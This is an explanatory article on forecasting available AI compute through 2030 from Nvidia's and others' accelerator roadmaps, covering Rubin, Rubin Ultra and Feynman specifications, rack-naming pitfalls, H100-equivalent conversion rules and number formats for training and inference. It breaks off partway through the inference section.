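# Using announced accelerator roadmaps to forecast available AI compute through 2030

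## What accelerator roadmaps are and how forecasters use them

An accelerator roadmap is a chip maker's public schedule of the AI chips it plans to sell over the next few years. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Makers announce new accelerators one to three years before shipping them, and forecasters use the announcements to estimate how much computing power, or compute, will exist in the future. They track compute because it limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies of it the company can run.

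Forecasts usually target 2030, and as of late 2026 there is less evidence for each later year. Past sales have been estimated. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, put the world's cumulative stock above the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. For 2027 and 2028, forecasters can use announced products. The roadmap that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed in March 2026 ends with a chip family named Feynman, which the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research places in 2028. For later years Huang gave only a pace, "Every single year, brand new architecture" (NVIDIA 2026, transcript). A forecast for 2030 therefore has to extrapolate at least 2029 and 2030.

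### What a roadmap contains, and why vendors publish one

Nvidia presented its recent roadmaps at GTC, its developer conference. An entry has a product name, a year and usually one or two headline figures. The entry for Rubin Ultra, shown in March 2025, was fairly detailed. Data Center Dynamics reported that it gave a date (the second half of 2027), a speed for each GPU and a power draw of about 600 kilowatts per rack.

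Roadmaps give less detail about more distant products. For Feynman, Nvidia named a new CPU, a companion chip for running models and the networking parts, but Huang gave no speed for the GPU in his March 2026 roadmap remarks. In November 2026 the company added Rubin HPC, a scientific computing chip due in 2028 with "more than 50,000" cores, the small arithmetic units inside a GPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026), Nvidia withheld the memory capacity and bandwidth. Today's Rubin has 28,672 cores, so the outlet inferred that the new part needs more silicon, perhaps four dies where Rubin has two. Readers of roadmaps often fill gaps this way, and some published charts are partly reconstructions. In *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, The Next Platform says its staff added missing chips to one Nvidia roadmap and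 corrected the calendar years.

Nvidia kept its plans private for some years before the generative AI boom. The Next Platform dates the first roadmap of the new era to a financial presentation at the end of 2023, and attributes the change to buyers' need to have money, land, power, cooling and systems ready at the same time. Huang gave the same reason at GTC in 2025, saying he was showing the roadmap because customers must plan land and power "two to three years out". A company that wants Rubin Ultra racks in late 2027 needs a building that can supply and cool 600 kilowatts per rack, and its engineers have to start on that building long before the chip exists.

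Suppliers also need advance notice. In the March 2026 keynote, Huang used the roadmap to tell Nvidia's partners that he wanted much more capacity for copper and optical links. A roadmap is also a sales document shown to customers, so forecasters keep in mind that vendors have a reason to pick the most flattering speed and the earliest date they can defend.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers such as 1.5 and 2.25. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing the total FLOP in a training run by the cluster's FLOP/s gives the time the run takes. For example, a cluster working at 10²⁰ FLOP/s needs a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

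A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Four bits (FP4) can distinguish at most 16 values, eight bits (FP8) at most 256 and sixteen bits (FP16) at most 65,536. Shorter formats are less precise but run faster. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits roughly doubles the throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Announced figures can differ from this rule. Nvidia gave 15 exaFLOP/s at FP4 and 5 at FP8 for the Rubin Ultra rack, so a speed quoted without its format could be misread by a factor of three.

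A die is one piece of silicon. A package is the unit that Nvidia sells as a GPU, and it holds several dies. A rack is a cabinet that links many packages into one machine. The running example from here on is Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which began shipping in volume in 2026 and holds 72 packages of two dies each, or 144 dies. GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* reports that Huang announced the rack in March 2025 as the NVL144, named for its number of dies. Nvidia now sells it as the NVL72, named for its number of packages. A forecaster who multiplied the speed of one package by 144 would overestimate the rack's compute by a factor of two.

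H100-equivalents (H100e) express a mixed fleet of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak FP8 speed by that of the H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. An H100 peaks at about 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8, and the March 2025 announcement gave the Vera Rubin rack 1.2 exaFLOP/s, so one rack counts as about 600 H100e, or a little over eight per package. Other forecasters use different conversion rules and get different totals for the same chips.

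### The calculation

With these units, nearly every hardware forecast comes down to one sum:

**installed compute in year T = Σ (units shipped × FLOP/s per unit) − FLOP/s of retired chips**

The sum runs over every maker and every year up to T. A second line turns it into useful work:

**delivered compute = installed compute × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload gets. A Vera Rubin rack with a peak of 1.2 exaFLOP/s and a utilisation of 40% delivers 0.48 exaFLOP/s.

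One term of the sum, for example, is the compute of the TPUs that Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it shipped about 800,000 TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e per chip. Compute had doubled in a quarter while the number of chips had risen by about 65%, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

A roadmap gives only one factor in that multiplication, the FLOP/s per unit, along with a date. It doesn't give the number of units. For past years, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes models that estimate this number for Nvidia and AMD by dividing reported revenue among the chip types on sale. For future years, forecasters look for evidence of production, and contracts are better evidence than slides. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported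 that Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion. Factory capacity also matters, because nearly all leading accelerators come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. Epoch AI considers this memory perhaps the tightest constraint on output in late 2025.

The retirement term is small at present. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, because recent shipments dominate the stock. If shipments of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of all compute ever shipped. At 1.5-fold growth the share is about 20%, so the omission would matter more in a slower market. Epoch AI's totals also run somewhat ahead of installed compute, because they include delivered chips that are still waiting for a data centre.

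### Two checks on the sum

Somebody has to pay for the chips and somebody has to power them. Each condition gives a separate estimate of the same quantity:

**compute that buyers can afford = money × FLOP/s per dollar**

**compute that they can run = power × FLOP/s per watt**

If the count of units gives more compute than either line allows, the count is wrong or the budget is.

Huang's claim in the March 2026 keynote that Nvidia's supply chain could manufacture "thousands a week" of the Vera Rubin systems can be checked against revenue. Shilov puts Rubin revenue in its first quarter of production shipments at nearly $20 billion. If a Rubin package cost the same as an H100 did in 2022, which Epoch AI puts at $34,000, the 72 packages in a rack would cost about $2.4 million, and $20 billion would buy about 8,000 racks, or about 630 a week. The true number is almost certainly lower, because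 prices have risen with each generation. Huang was not necessarily wrong, since he was describing capacity and the product had barely launched. But a forecaster who had entered 2,000 racks a week for that quarter would have overestimated shipments by at least a factor of three.

The power check works in the same way. Epoch AI puts a current chip's power draw at about 1,000 watts at full load, and says that a data centre draws roughly twice the power of its chips once servers, networking and cooling are included. A one-gigawatt site can therefore run about 500,000 such chips. Dividing a whole data centre's budget by the price of bare chips, or its power supply by their wattage, overstates the compute.

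The two checks are also less independent than they look. Epoch AI finds that compute per dollar and compute per watt have improved at about the same rate, so power draw per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. A forecast that spending on chips will grow fivefold therefore implies that their power draw will also grow about fivefold.

### Forecasts from roadmaps and forecasts from trends

A roadmap-based forecast adds up compute product by product, multiplying the number of packages expected to ship by the speed of each. For example, it might count Rubin packages in 2027 and Rubin Ultra packages after that. A trend-based forecast instead extends a growth rate without counting individual products. Forecasters now most often use Epoch AI's estimate that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

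Trends are easy to apply, but small differences in the assumed growth rate compound into large differences in the forecast. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies quarterly additions by 39, while twofold growth multiplies them by 16 and threefold growth by 81. The rate has also changed before. Epoch AI estimates that it was about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100. A forecaster who had carried that rate forward for three years would have expected a 216-fold rise, compared with about 16-fold at a rate of 2.5-fold a year.

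Product schedules can help forecasters distinguish a lull from a lasting slowdown, which a trend line alone cannot do. In October 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that growth was slowing further. The signs were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggested that they might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. In its accounts for the next quarter, Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin rack had shipped. This makes a lull more plausible, though one quarter of revenue is not enough to rule out a lasting slowdown.

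A weakness of roadmaps is that they rely on the vendor's word. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported a rumour that a new Nvidia rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rumour.

Roadmaps also leave out growth in the number of chips made, which accounts for about half of the growth in compute. Epoch AI finds that the speed of a single accelerator has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If the chips actually shipped have improved at that pace, the other factor of about 1.6 in the 2.5-fold annual growth in new compute comes from making more of them.

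Most published forecasts therefore mix the two methods. They take chip speeds from the roadmaps through 2028 and from the long-run trend afterwards, and they estimate volumes from trends in spending, factory output or power. When two such forecasts differ for 2030, the cause is more likely to be their volumes and their chip speeds for 2029 and 2030 than the announced specifications, which both take from the same slides.

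Three kinds of forecaster come up repeatedly. Epoch AI openly publishes estimates of past chip sales, which many other projections start from. Its 90% intervals mostly span a factor of about two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* to support a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast counts only chips above a performance threshold set just below Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Industry analysts such as SemiAnalysis sell detailed shipment models to investors and suppliers, and outsiders can see only part of how the models work. Epoch AI draws on analysts' estimates, especially where companies disclose little, and is least confident in its numbers for Amazon. Agreement between a public forecast and a commercial one is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

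## What Nvidia has announced for Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman

As of December 2026, Nvidia's roadmap runs from Blackwell Ultra (2025) through Rubin and Rubin Ultra to Feynman (2028). The table gives the latest announced figures, with speeds per package in petaFLOP/s. Reports since June 2026 have cast doubt on whether Rubin Ultra will have four dies and a 144-package rack.

| | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
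|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Dies per package | 2 | 2 | 4 | stacked, number not announced |
| FP4 peak | 15 | 50 | 100 | not announced |
| FP8 peak | 5 | 17.5 | about 35 | not announced |
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1 TB | custom, size not announced |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 32 TB/s | not announced |
| Packages per rack | 72 | 72 | 144 | 144 |
| Rack power | – | about 180 kW, derived | 600 kW | not announced |
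| First figures | March 2025 | March 2025 | March 2025 | none |
| Latest change | – | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |

Nvidia announced some of these numbers per rack, so a few entries are rack figures divided by the number of packages in the rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* gives FP8 speeds of 0.36 exaFLOP/s for a Blackwell Ultra rack and 5 exaFLOP/s for a Rubin Ultra rack, or 5 and about 35 petaFLOP/s per package.

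The power figure for Rubin is less certain. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site allow for 40,000 Rubin packages, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts each, or 180 kilowatts for 72. These figures probably include cooling and other site equipment, whereas the 600 kilowatts for Rubin Ultra covers only the rack. A weaker source, AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, puts the Rubin package alone at about 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

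### Revisions to Rubin

Rubin's arithmetic speed has barely changed since Nvidia first announced it. In March 2025 the company promised 3.6 exaFLOP/s in FP4 and 1.2 in FP8 for the rack. At the launch in January 2026 it gave 50 petaFLOP/s of FP4 per package for inference, which comes to the same 3.6 exaFLOP/s across the rack's 72 packages. Nvidia also gave a lower FP4 figure for training, 35 petaFLOP/s per package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. By June 2026 the rack's FP8 figure had risen by 5% to 1.26 exaFLOP/s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, which raises the rack from about 600 H100e to about 630.

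Journalists disagree about whether the 50 petaFLOP/s figure is dense or sparse. In 2025 Tom's Hardware called the rack's FP4 speed dense, which means that the chip performs every operation counted. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* called it sparse, which means that the count includes operations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero, and used "dense" only for the training figures. A forecaster who wants to count only operations the chip performs should therefore start from the training figure of 35 petaFLOP/s.

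Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has changed much more. Nvidia's target for each package rose from 13 TB/s in March 2025 to 20.5 that September and 22 in January 2026. In early September 2026, without an announcement, Nvidia cut it to 19.2 and cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between packages, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Observers found the changes by comparing old and new copies of Nvidia's product pages. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* described the new numbers as final and confirmed that the FP4 speeds had stayed at 50 and 35.

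Nvidia probably cut Rubin's bandwidth target because it had asked for faster memory than its suppliers could deliver in volume. The HBM4 memory standard specifies up to 2 TB/s per stack. Rubin has eight stacks, so standard parts would give about 16 TB/s, and the 22 TB/s target needed parts about a third faster. TechRadar cited a March 2026 SemiAnalysis note that two of the three suppliers were struggling to reach that speed. Even after the cut, Rubin has nearly 50% more bandwidth than Nvidia first announced.

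Nvidia made deeper cuts to the HGX Rubin NVL8, the eight-package board it sells for ordinary servers. It now lists the board at 130 petaFLOP/s of FP8 (16.25 per package) instead of 140. A Rubin package in a server is therefore about 7% slower than one in a rack. It also has less memory, roughly 250 GB.

Products can also leave the roadmap and come back. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, with 128 GB of graphics memory, but left it off the March 2026 roadmap. Six months later the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected the CPX to arrive in early 2027 with 288 GB of HBM4, according to Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026). Hardwareluxx added that Nvidia recommends one CPX for every Rubin package. If customers follow that advice, a forecast built on the March 2026 roadmap omits a chip that could sell in the same numbers as Rubin.

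### NVL144 and NVL576

The Vera Rubin rack has had two names because Nvidia changed what the number in the name counts. In March 2025 Huang said on stage that NVL72 was the wrong name for the Blackwell rack, which has 72 packages, because each package holds two dies. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reported that he apologised for the change in counting. Nvidia also counted dies when it named the Rubin Ultra rack NVL576. In January 2026 it went back to counting packages.

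Two names now each have two meanings. The table gives the FP4 speeds calculated from 50 petaFLOP/s per Rubin package and 100 petaFLOP/s per Rubin Ultra package.

| Name | Date and chip | What the number counts | Packages | Dies | FP4 peak, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | January 2026, Rubin | packages in one rack | 72 | 144 | 3.6 |
| NVL144 | March 2025, Rubin | dies in one rack | 72 | 144 | 3.6 |
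| NVL144 | March 2026, Rubin Ultra | packages in one rack | 144 | 576 | 14.4 |
| NVL576 | March 2025, Rubin Ultra | dies in one rack | 144 | 576 | 14.4 (Nvidia rounded to 15) |
| NVL576 | March 2026, Rubin Ultra | packages in eight linked racks | 576 | 2,304 | 57.6 |

The last row follows *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026). They describe the new NVL576 as eight racks of today's Oberon design joined by optical links, and they expect Nvidia to build it only in small numbers for testing.

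A forecaster who assumes the 2026 NVL144 is as fast as the 2025 version underestimates its speed by a factor of four. Confusing the two versions of NVL576 also produces a fourfold error. Counting the 576 dies in the 2025 rack as packages, at 100 petaFLOP/s each, gives 57.6 exaFLOP/s, whereas Nvidia announced 15 exaFLOP/s.

Experienced journalists have made these mistakes. Tom's Hardware divided the memory bandwidth of the Rubin Ultra rack announced in 2025, 4.6 PB/s, by 576 and was puzzled to find only 8 TB/s per GPU, less than Rubin's. Dividing by the 144 packages gives 32 TB/s. In *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, the Japanese hardware columnist 大原 (2026) listed the same rack as holding 288 Rubin Ultra packages, twice the real number. Dividing the rack's announced speed, 15 exaFLOP/s, by the package's, 100 petaFLOP/s, reveals both errors, because the result is 150, which is close to 144 and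 far from 288 or 576.

### Gains per package and per die

Nvidia claimed in 2025 that a Rubin Ultra rack would be 14 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack. The Rubin Ultra rack holds twice as many packages, each package holds twice as many dies, and each die is about 3.3 times as fast. These factors multiply to about 13, and the difference from 14 comes from Nvidia's rounding.

Speed per die rises with Rubin and then stays flat with Rubin Ultra, which doubles the speed of the package entirely by using twice as many dies. Blackwell Ultra delivers 15 petaFLOP/s of FP4 from two dies, or 7.5 per die. Rubin delivers 50 from two dies, or 25 per die, and Rubin Ultra delivers 100 from four, also 25 per die. FP8 speed per die follows the same pattern, at 2.5, 8.75 and about 8.7 petaFLOP/s.

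Rubin's gain depends on the FLOP figure used. Based on the training speed of 35 petaFLOP/s, a Rubin die is 2.3 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra die.

Nvidia's announced FP4 speed per package rises from 15 petaFLOP/s in 2025 to 100 petaFLOP/s in 2027, or about 2.6-fold a year. Part of this increase comes from moving from two dies per package to four, which doubles the factory output each package uses. Forecasters who extrapolate this rate and multiply it by growth in the number of packages will count the extra silicon twice if they estimated the number of packages from factory capacity and assumed two dies in each.

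Counting dies avoids the problem. If TSMC can make four million Rubin dies in some period, they provide 100 zettaFLOP/s (10²³ FLOP/s) of FP4 compute whether Nvidia puts them into two million Rubin packages or one million Rubin Ultra packages.

### Whether Rubin Ultra still stands

Nvidia has not publicly withdrawn Rubin Ultra. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Nvidia still showed a package with four dies and 1 TB of memory, and a new rack named Kyber with 144 packages. Later reports have contradicted both the package design and the rack.

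In June 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra package. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relayed the claim that a two-die design would replace it because of "manufacturing execution concerns". Schilling, in *Probleme beim Packaging*, attributed the cancellation to problems with packaging, the stage where a manufacturer mounts the dies on a shared base.

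大原 gave the most detailed account, citing several unnamed sources. Rubin Ultra's base had 180 layers of wiring. It warped in several directions, dies and wires peeled away, and the first prototype did not work. Nvidia and TSMC made a second prototype, which also failed, though the outcome was still unknown when Nvidia showed the roadmap in March. 大原 also pointed out that Nvidia's roadmap slide at the Computex trade show in June left out Rubin Ultra. The slide left out some other products too, so the omission is weaker evidence than it seems.

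Separately, SemiAnalysis reported in July that Nvidia had delayed the Kyber rack by more than 12 months, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). Kyber replaces thousands of cables with a large circuit board called the midplane. TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) reported that the midplane was too hard to manufacture. James's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reported that Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap after customers objected to it.

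Nvidia denied that its Kyber rack was delayed and said its roadmap was unchanged. Suppliers in Taiwan told Tu (2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*) that a late rack was unlikely to change the plans for the chips. A two-die Rubin Ultra in today's rack in 2027 would be consistent with most of these statements, but not with Nvidia's denial of the delay.

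Most of these articles repeat SemiAnalysis, so they count as one source, and 大原's informants may be a second. Still, the account of the failed prototypes is specific, and Nvidia has published no new Rubin Ultra speeds since March. A forecaster should probably keep 2027 as the date, treat a four-die Rubin Ultra as unlikely that year, and treat the rack design as uncertain.

If Rubin Ultra ships with two dies at Rubin's speed, each package delivers 50 petaFLOP/s instead of 100. A rack of 72 packages then delivers 3.6 exaFLOP/s instead of the 14.4 announced for Kyber. The effect on the world's total compute is much smaller if Nvidia uses the spare dies in more packages.

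The Rubin HPC will probably have four dies, which suggests that Nvidia still plans larger packages. It would go on sale in 2028, a year later than Nvidia first planned to sell a four-die package.

### Feynman

Nvidia has published no FLOP figure for Feynman in any number format. The two features it has announced for the GPU are stacked dies and custom high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware expects the memory to exceed 1 TB per package.

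Nvidia has announced more about the parts around the GPU. The new CPU is named Rosa, and a new version of NVLink will use light to carry signals between racks. The optical links would let Nvidia join eight Kyber racks into one machine of 1,152 packages, the NVL1152. Patel and colleagues warn that this system is years away and that the roadmap is "highly likely to shift". Linking more packages can help a large model run efficiently, but it does not increase the number of packages Nvidia makes.

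Feynman also comes with an inference chip, the LP40, part of a line of processors from Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed for $20 billion. These chips keep data in fast on-die memory, which lets them generate text quickly for each user. They add modestly to peak compute. A rack of 256 LP30s, the current version, reaches 315 petaFLOP/s in FP8, about a quarter of a Vera Rubin rack. Samsung makes the LP30, so it doesn't use any of Nvidia's TSMC capacity. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to move the LP40 to TSMC, where it would compete with GPUs for capacity.

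The Next Platform expects Feynman's GPU to use a newer lithography process that halves the largest die a factory can print, from 858 to 429 square millimetres, and concludes that a package will hold at least eight dies. Eight dies of that size would have the same total area as the four in the original Rubin Ultra, so the extra speed would have to come from denser circuits. Even with this estimate, stacking makes FLOP/s hard to predict. Stacking only cache memory would free some room for arithmetic units, while stacking the arithmetic units themselves could bring a far larger gain.

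### Filling in 2028 to 2030

Nvidia has not announced a speed for Feynman, so the extrapolation has to begin in 2028, the year the roadmap lists it for. Nvidia has named no GPU for 2029 or 2030. The Next Platform expects a Feynman Ultra, and Nvidia's recent pattern of following a new design with an enlarged version would put it in 2029 and another new design in 2030. The pace of past releases is the only official guide to those years. The roadmap has a new GPU architecture every couple of years and an update to the GPU family every year, as Tom's Hardware reported, although Huang spoke of a new architecture every year. Huang stepped down as chief executive on 12 November 2026, according to HCC's *De geschiedenis van NVIDIA*, a Dutch history of the company.

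A forecaster can extend the long-run trend of about 1.6-fold growth a year or assume that Nvidia will repeat its latest gains. In FP8, those gains were 3.5-fold from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin and twofold from Rubin to Rubin Ultra. The table shows the projected FP8 petaFLOP/s per package under each assumption.

| Assumption | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-die Rubin Ultra, then 1.6-fold a year | 17.5 | 28 | 45 | 72 |
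| Four-die Rubin Ultra, then 1.6-fold a year | 35 | 56 | 90 | 143 |
| Four-die Rubin Ultra, then 3.5-fold, twofold, 3.5-fold | 35 | 123 | 245 | 858 |

The estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of twelve. The highest estimate is the least plausible because it requires a package 49 times as fast as Rubin within four years. It assumes that Nvidia can repeat its largest recent gain per die twice and double the silicon in each package again after its first attempt reportedly failed.

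The first two rows differ only in whether Rubin Ultra has two dies or four, and extending the trend keeps that factor of two through 2030. Much of the difference comes from counting packages instead of dies. A forecaster who estimates speed per die and the number of dies separately gets the same 2027 total in both cases and can extend it to 2030 without guessing how Nvidia will package the chips.

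## Choosing which FLOP figure to count

After counting the dies, a forecaster still has to assign each one a speed. Nvidia gives three figures for the current Rubin package: 50 petaFLOP/s at FP4 for inference (running a trained model), 35 at FP4 for training and 17.5 at FP8. Depending on the figure and the conversion rule, one package counts as about 6 to 25 H100e, so two forecasters who agree on every shipment can differ by a factor of four in total compute.

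### Why one chip has several peak speeds

The circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers is much smaller than the one that multiplies two 8-bit numbers, so a designer can fit more 4-bit circuits on a die. This is why speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves, but designers can favour one format. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8. The H100 has no FP4 circuits and has to convert 4-bit numbers to a longer format before multiplying them.

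FP4 can represent only 16 values, which would be too coarse for a whole model, so chips combine it with scaling. In NVFP4, the version Nvidia quotes for Rubin, every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings average storage to 4.5 bits per number.

On several generations of Nvidia GPUs, the listed sparse speed is twice the dense speed, because the chips can skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are zero. At FP8, the H100 is listed at 1,979 teraFLOP/s dense and 3,958 sparse. Few workloads reach the sparse speed, because setting half the weights of a large model to zero makes it less accurate, so few developers do it. The H100's sheet also lists 1,979 as the sparse speed at FP16, and a forecaster who uses that figure for FP16 overstates the chip's dense speed by a factor of two.

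When Nvidia introduced Blackwell in 2024, it gave the chip's FP4 performance as 20 petaFLOP/s, a sparse figure. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200, the Blackwell chip for ordinary servers, at 9 petaFLOP/s dense.

Nvidia's January 2026 launch announcement attributed Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s to a newer technique, a hardware compression engine that adapts to the data. Developers don't have to prune the model first, but the gain varies with how much the engine can compress. The training figure of 35 petaFLOP/s assumes that the chip skips no operations. If it skips a share *s* of them, its effective speed is 35 ÷ (1 − *s*) petaFLOP/s, so it must skip 30% to reach 50.

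The FP8 figure of 17.5 petaFLOP/s fits this reading because it is exactly half of 35, as the rule of thumb predicts for two dense speeds. Blackwell Ultra breaks the rule, so the match isn't proof, but it supports treating 50 as an upper limit.

### The conversion rules

With the H100's exact speed filled in, Epoch AI's FP8 rule is:

**H100e = dense FP8 speed ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s**

The rule needs one number from each data sheet, and it gives a chip no credit for being fast at FP4.

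AI 2027's compute forecast uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules:

**TPP = dense speed in teraFLOP/s × bits per number**

**H100e = TPP ÷ 15,800**

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the export rules, multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at FP8 and 989 × 16 = 15,824 at FP16, so the choice between them makes almost no difference. Other chips have a different TPP in each format. The export rules use the highest and count only dense speeds.

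Older analyses divide a chip's FP16 speed by the H100's 989 teraFLOP/s, because FP16 was the usual training format for years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that dedicated FP16 units ran about ten times as fast as earlier 32-bit arithmetic. A fourth rule uses memory bandwidth instead of FLOP/s, dividing the chip's bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

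One organisation may use more than one rule. Epoch AI, for example, uses TPP instead of the FP8 rule to calculate performance per dollar. A Blackwell Ultra package counts as 2.5 H100e under the FP8 rule and 3.8 under TPP at FP4, so multiplying one series by the other can introduce a 50% error.

Forecasters still count compute in H100 equivalents, although by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most of the chips they now convert to this unit have FP4 circuits that the H100 lacks.

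### One Rubin package under each rule

The table applies the rules to the figures Nvidia announced in March 2025 and to those it listed by the end of 2026. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s.

| Rule | H100 | Rubin, March 2025 | H100e | Rubin, late 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 1.98 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| TPP, from the FP4 inference speed | 15,832 | 200,000 | 12.6 | 200,000 | 12.6 |
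| TPP, from the FP4 training speed | 15,832 | not announced | – | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| FP4 inference speed over the H100's FP8 speed | 1.98 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 13 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 5.7 |

In 2025 the FP8 rule gave 8.4 and the TPP rule gave 12.6, which is 50% higher. Almost all of the gap came from the compressed FP4 speed. Nvidia later published a dense training figure, and with it both rules give 8.8. FP16 would also give 8.8 if Rubin's FP16 speed is half its FP8 speed, but Nvidia's headline figures for Rubin don't include FP16.

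The ratio of 25 compares Rubin's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. This is defensible because a company that serves a model at FP4 on Rubin may well have served it at FP8 on the H100, and its peak speed does rise 25-fold. But using it means counting 4-bit and 8-bit operations as equal work, and it includes the gain from compression. Using Rubin's dense FP4 speed instead gives a ratio of 18.

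The bandwidth figure has changed the most between editions of the specification, and was 6.6 H100e before the September cut. The late-2026 figures for a Vera Rubin rack of 72 packages range from about 410 H100e by bandwidth to about 1,800 H100e by the mixed-format ratio.

### Speeds for training

Training is harder to do in short formats than inference is. Each step changes the weights by tiny amounts, and a format with 16 values would round most of those changes away. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in a longer format and convert to a shorter one only for the large matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all the FLOP.

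FP8 has a good public record for training. DeepSeek used it for most of the matrix arithmetic in training V3, a large model released in December 2024. The evidence for FP4 is newer and comes mostly from Nvidia, which sells the hardware. Its researchers reported in 2025 that a 12-billion-parameter model pretrained in NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, closely matched the accuracy of an FP8 run. In December 2025 the company said it was using NVFP4 to train the two larger Nemotron 3 models. Those models are well below the frontier, and the leading laboratories seldom publish the formats they use. A forecaster can reasonably assume FP8 for frontier training up to 2026 and a growing share of FP4 after that.

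Rubin's gain over Blackwell Ultra depends on the precision counted, at 3.5-fold for FP8 and 2.3-fold for dense FP4. Nvidia timed 1,024 GPUs training DeepSeek-V3 to a fixed quality threshold, and tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, da 16 a circa 4 minuti su DeepSeek* reports 4.14 minutes for Vera Rubin against 8.03 for GB300, the rack version of Blackwell Ultra. That 1.9-fold gain is below both ratios. The time includes communication between GPUs, which improved less than arithmetic did, and a short benchmark may not predict performance on a months-long frontier run. Even so, the result is much closer to the FP4 ratio than to the FP8 one, so a training forecast that weights the two chips by FP8 speed probably overstates what Rubin adds.

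The format also changes what a FLOP total means. A cluster of Rubin packages performs twice as many operations per second at FP4 as at FP8, so it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in half the time, but with less precise arithmetic. A forecast of training runs has to state the format so that readers can compare its totals with those of past runs.

### Speeds for inference

FP4 is already common for inference. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in 4 bits, and NVIDIA describes using a mix of FP4 and FP8 routines on GB300 to run agentic coding workloads, in which a model works through a task over many steps. The more serious difficulty is that arithmetic often isn't what limits inference.

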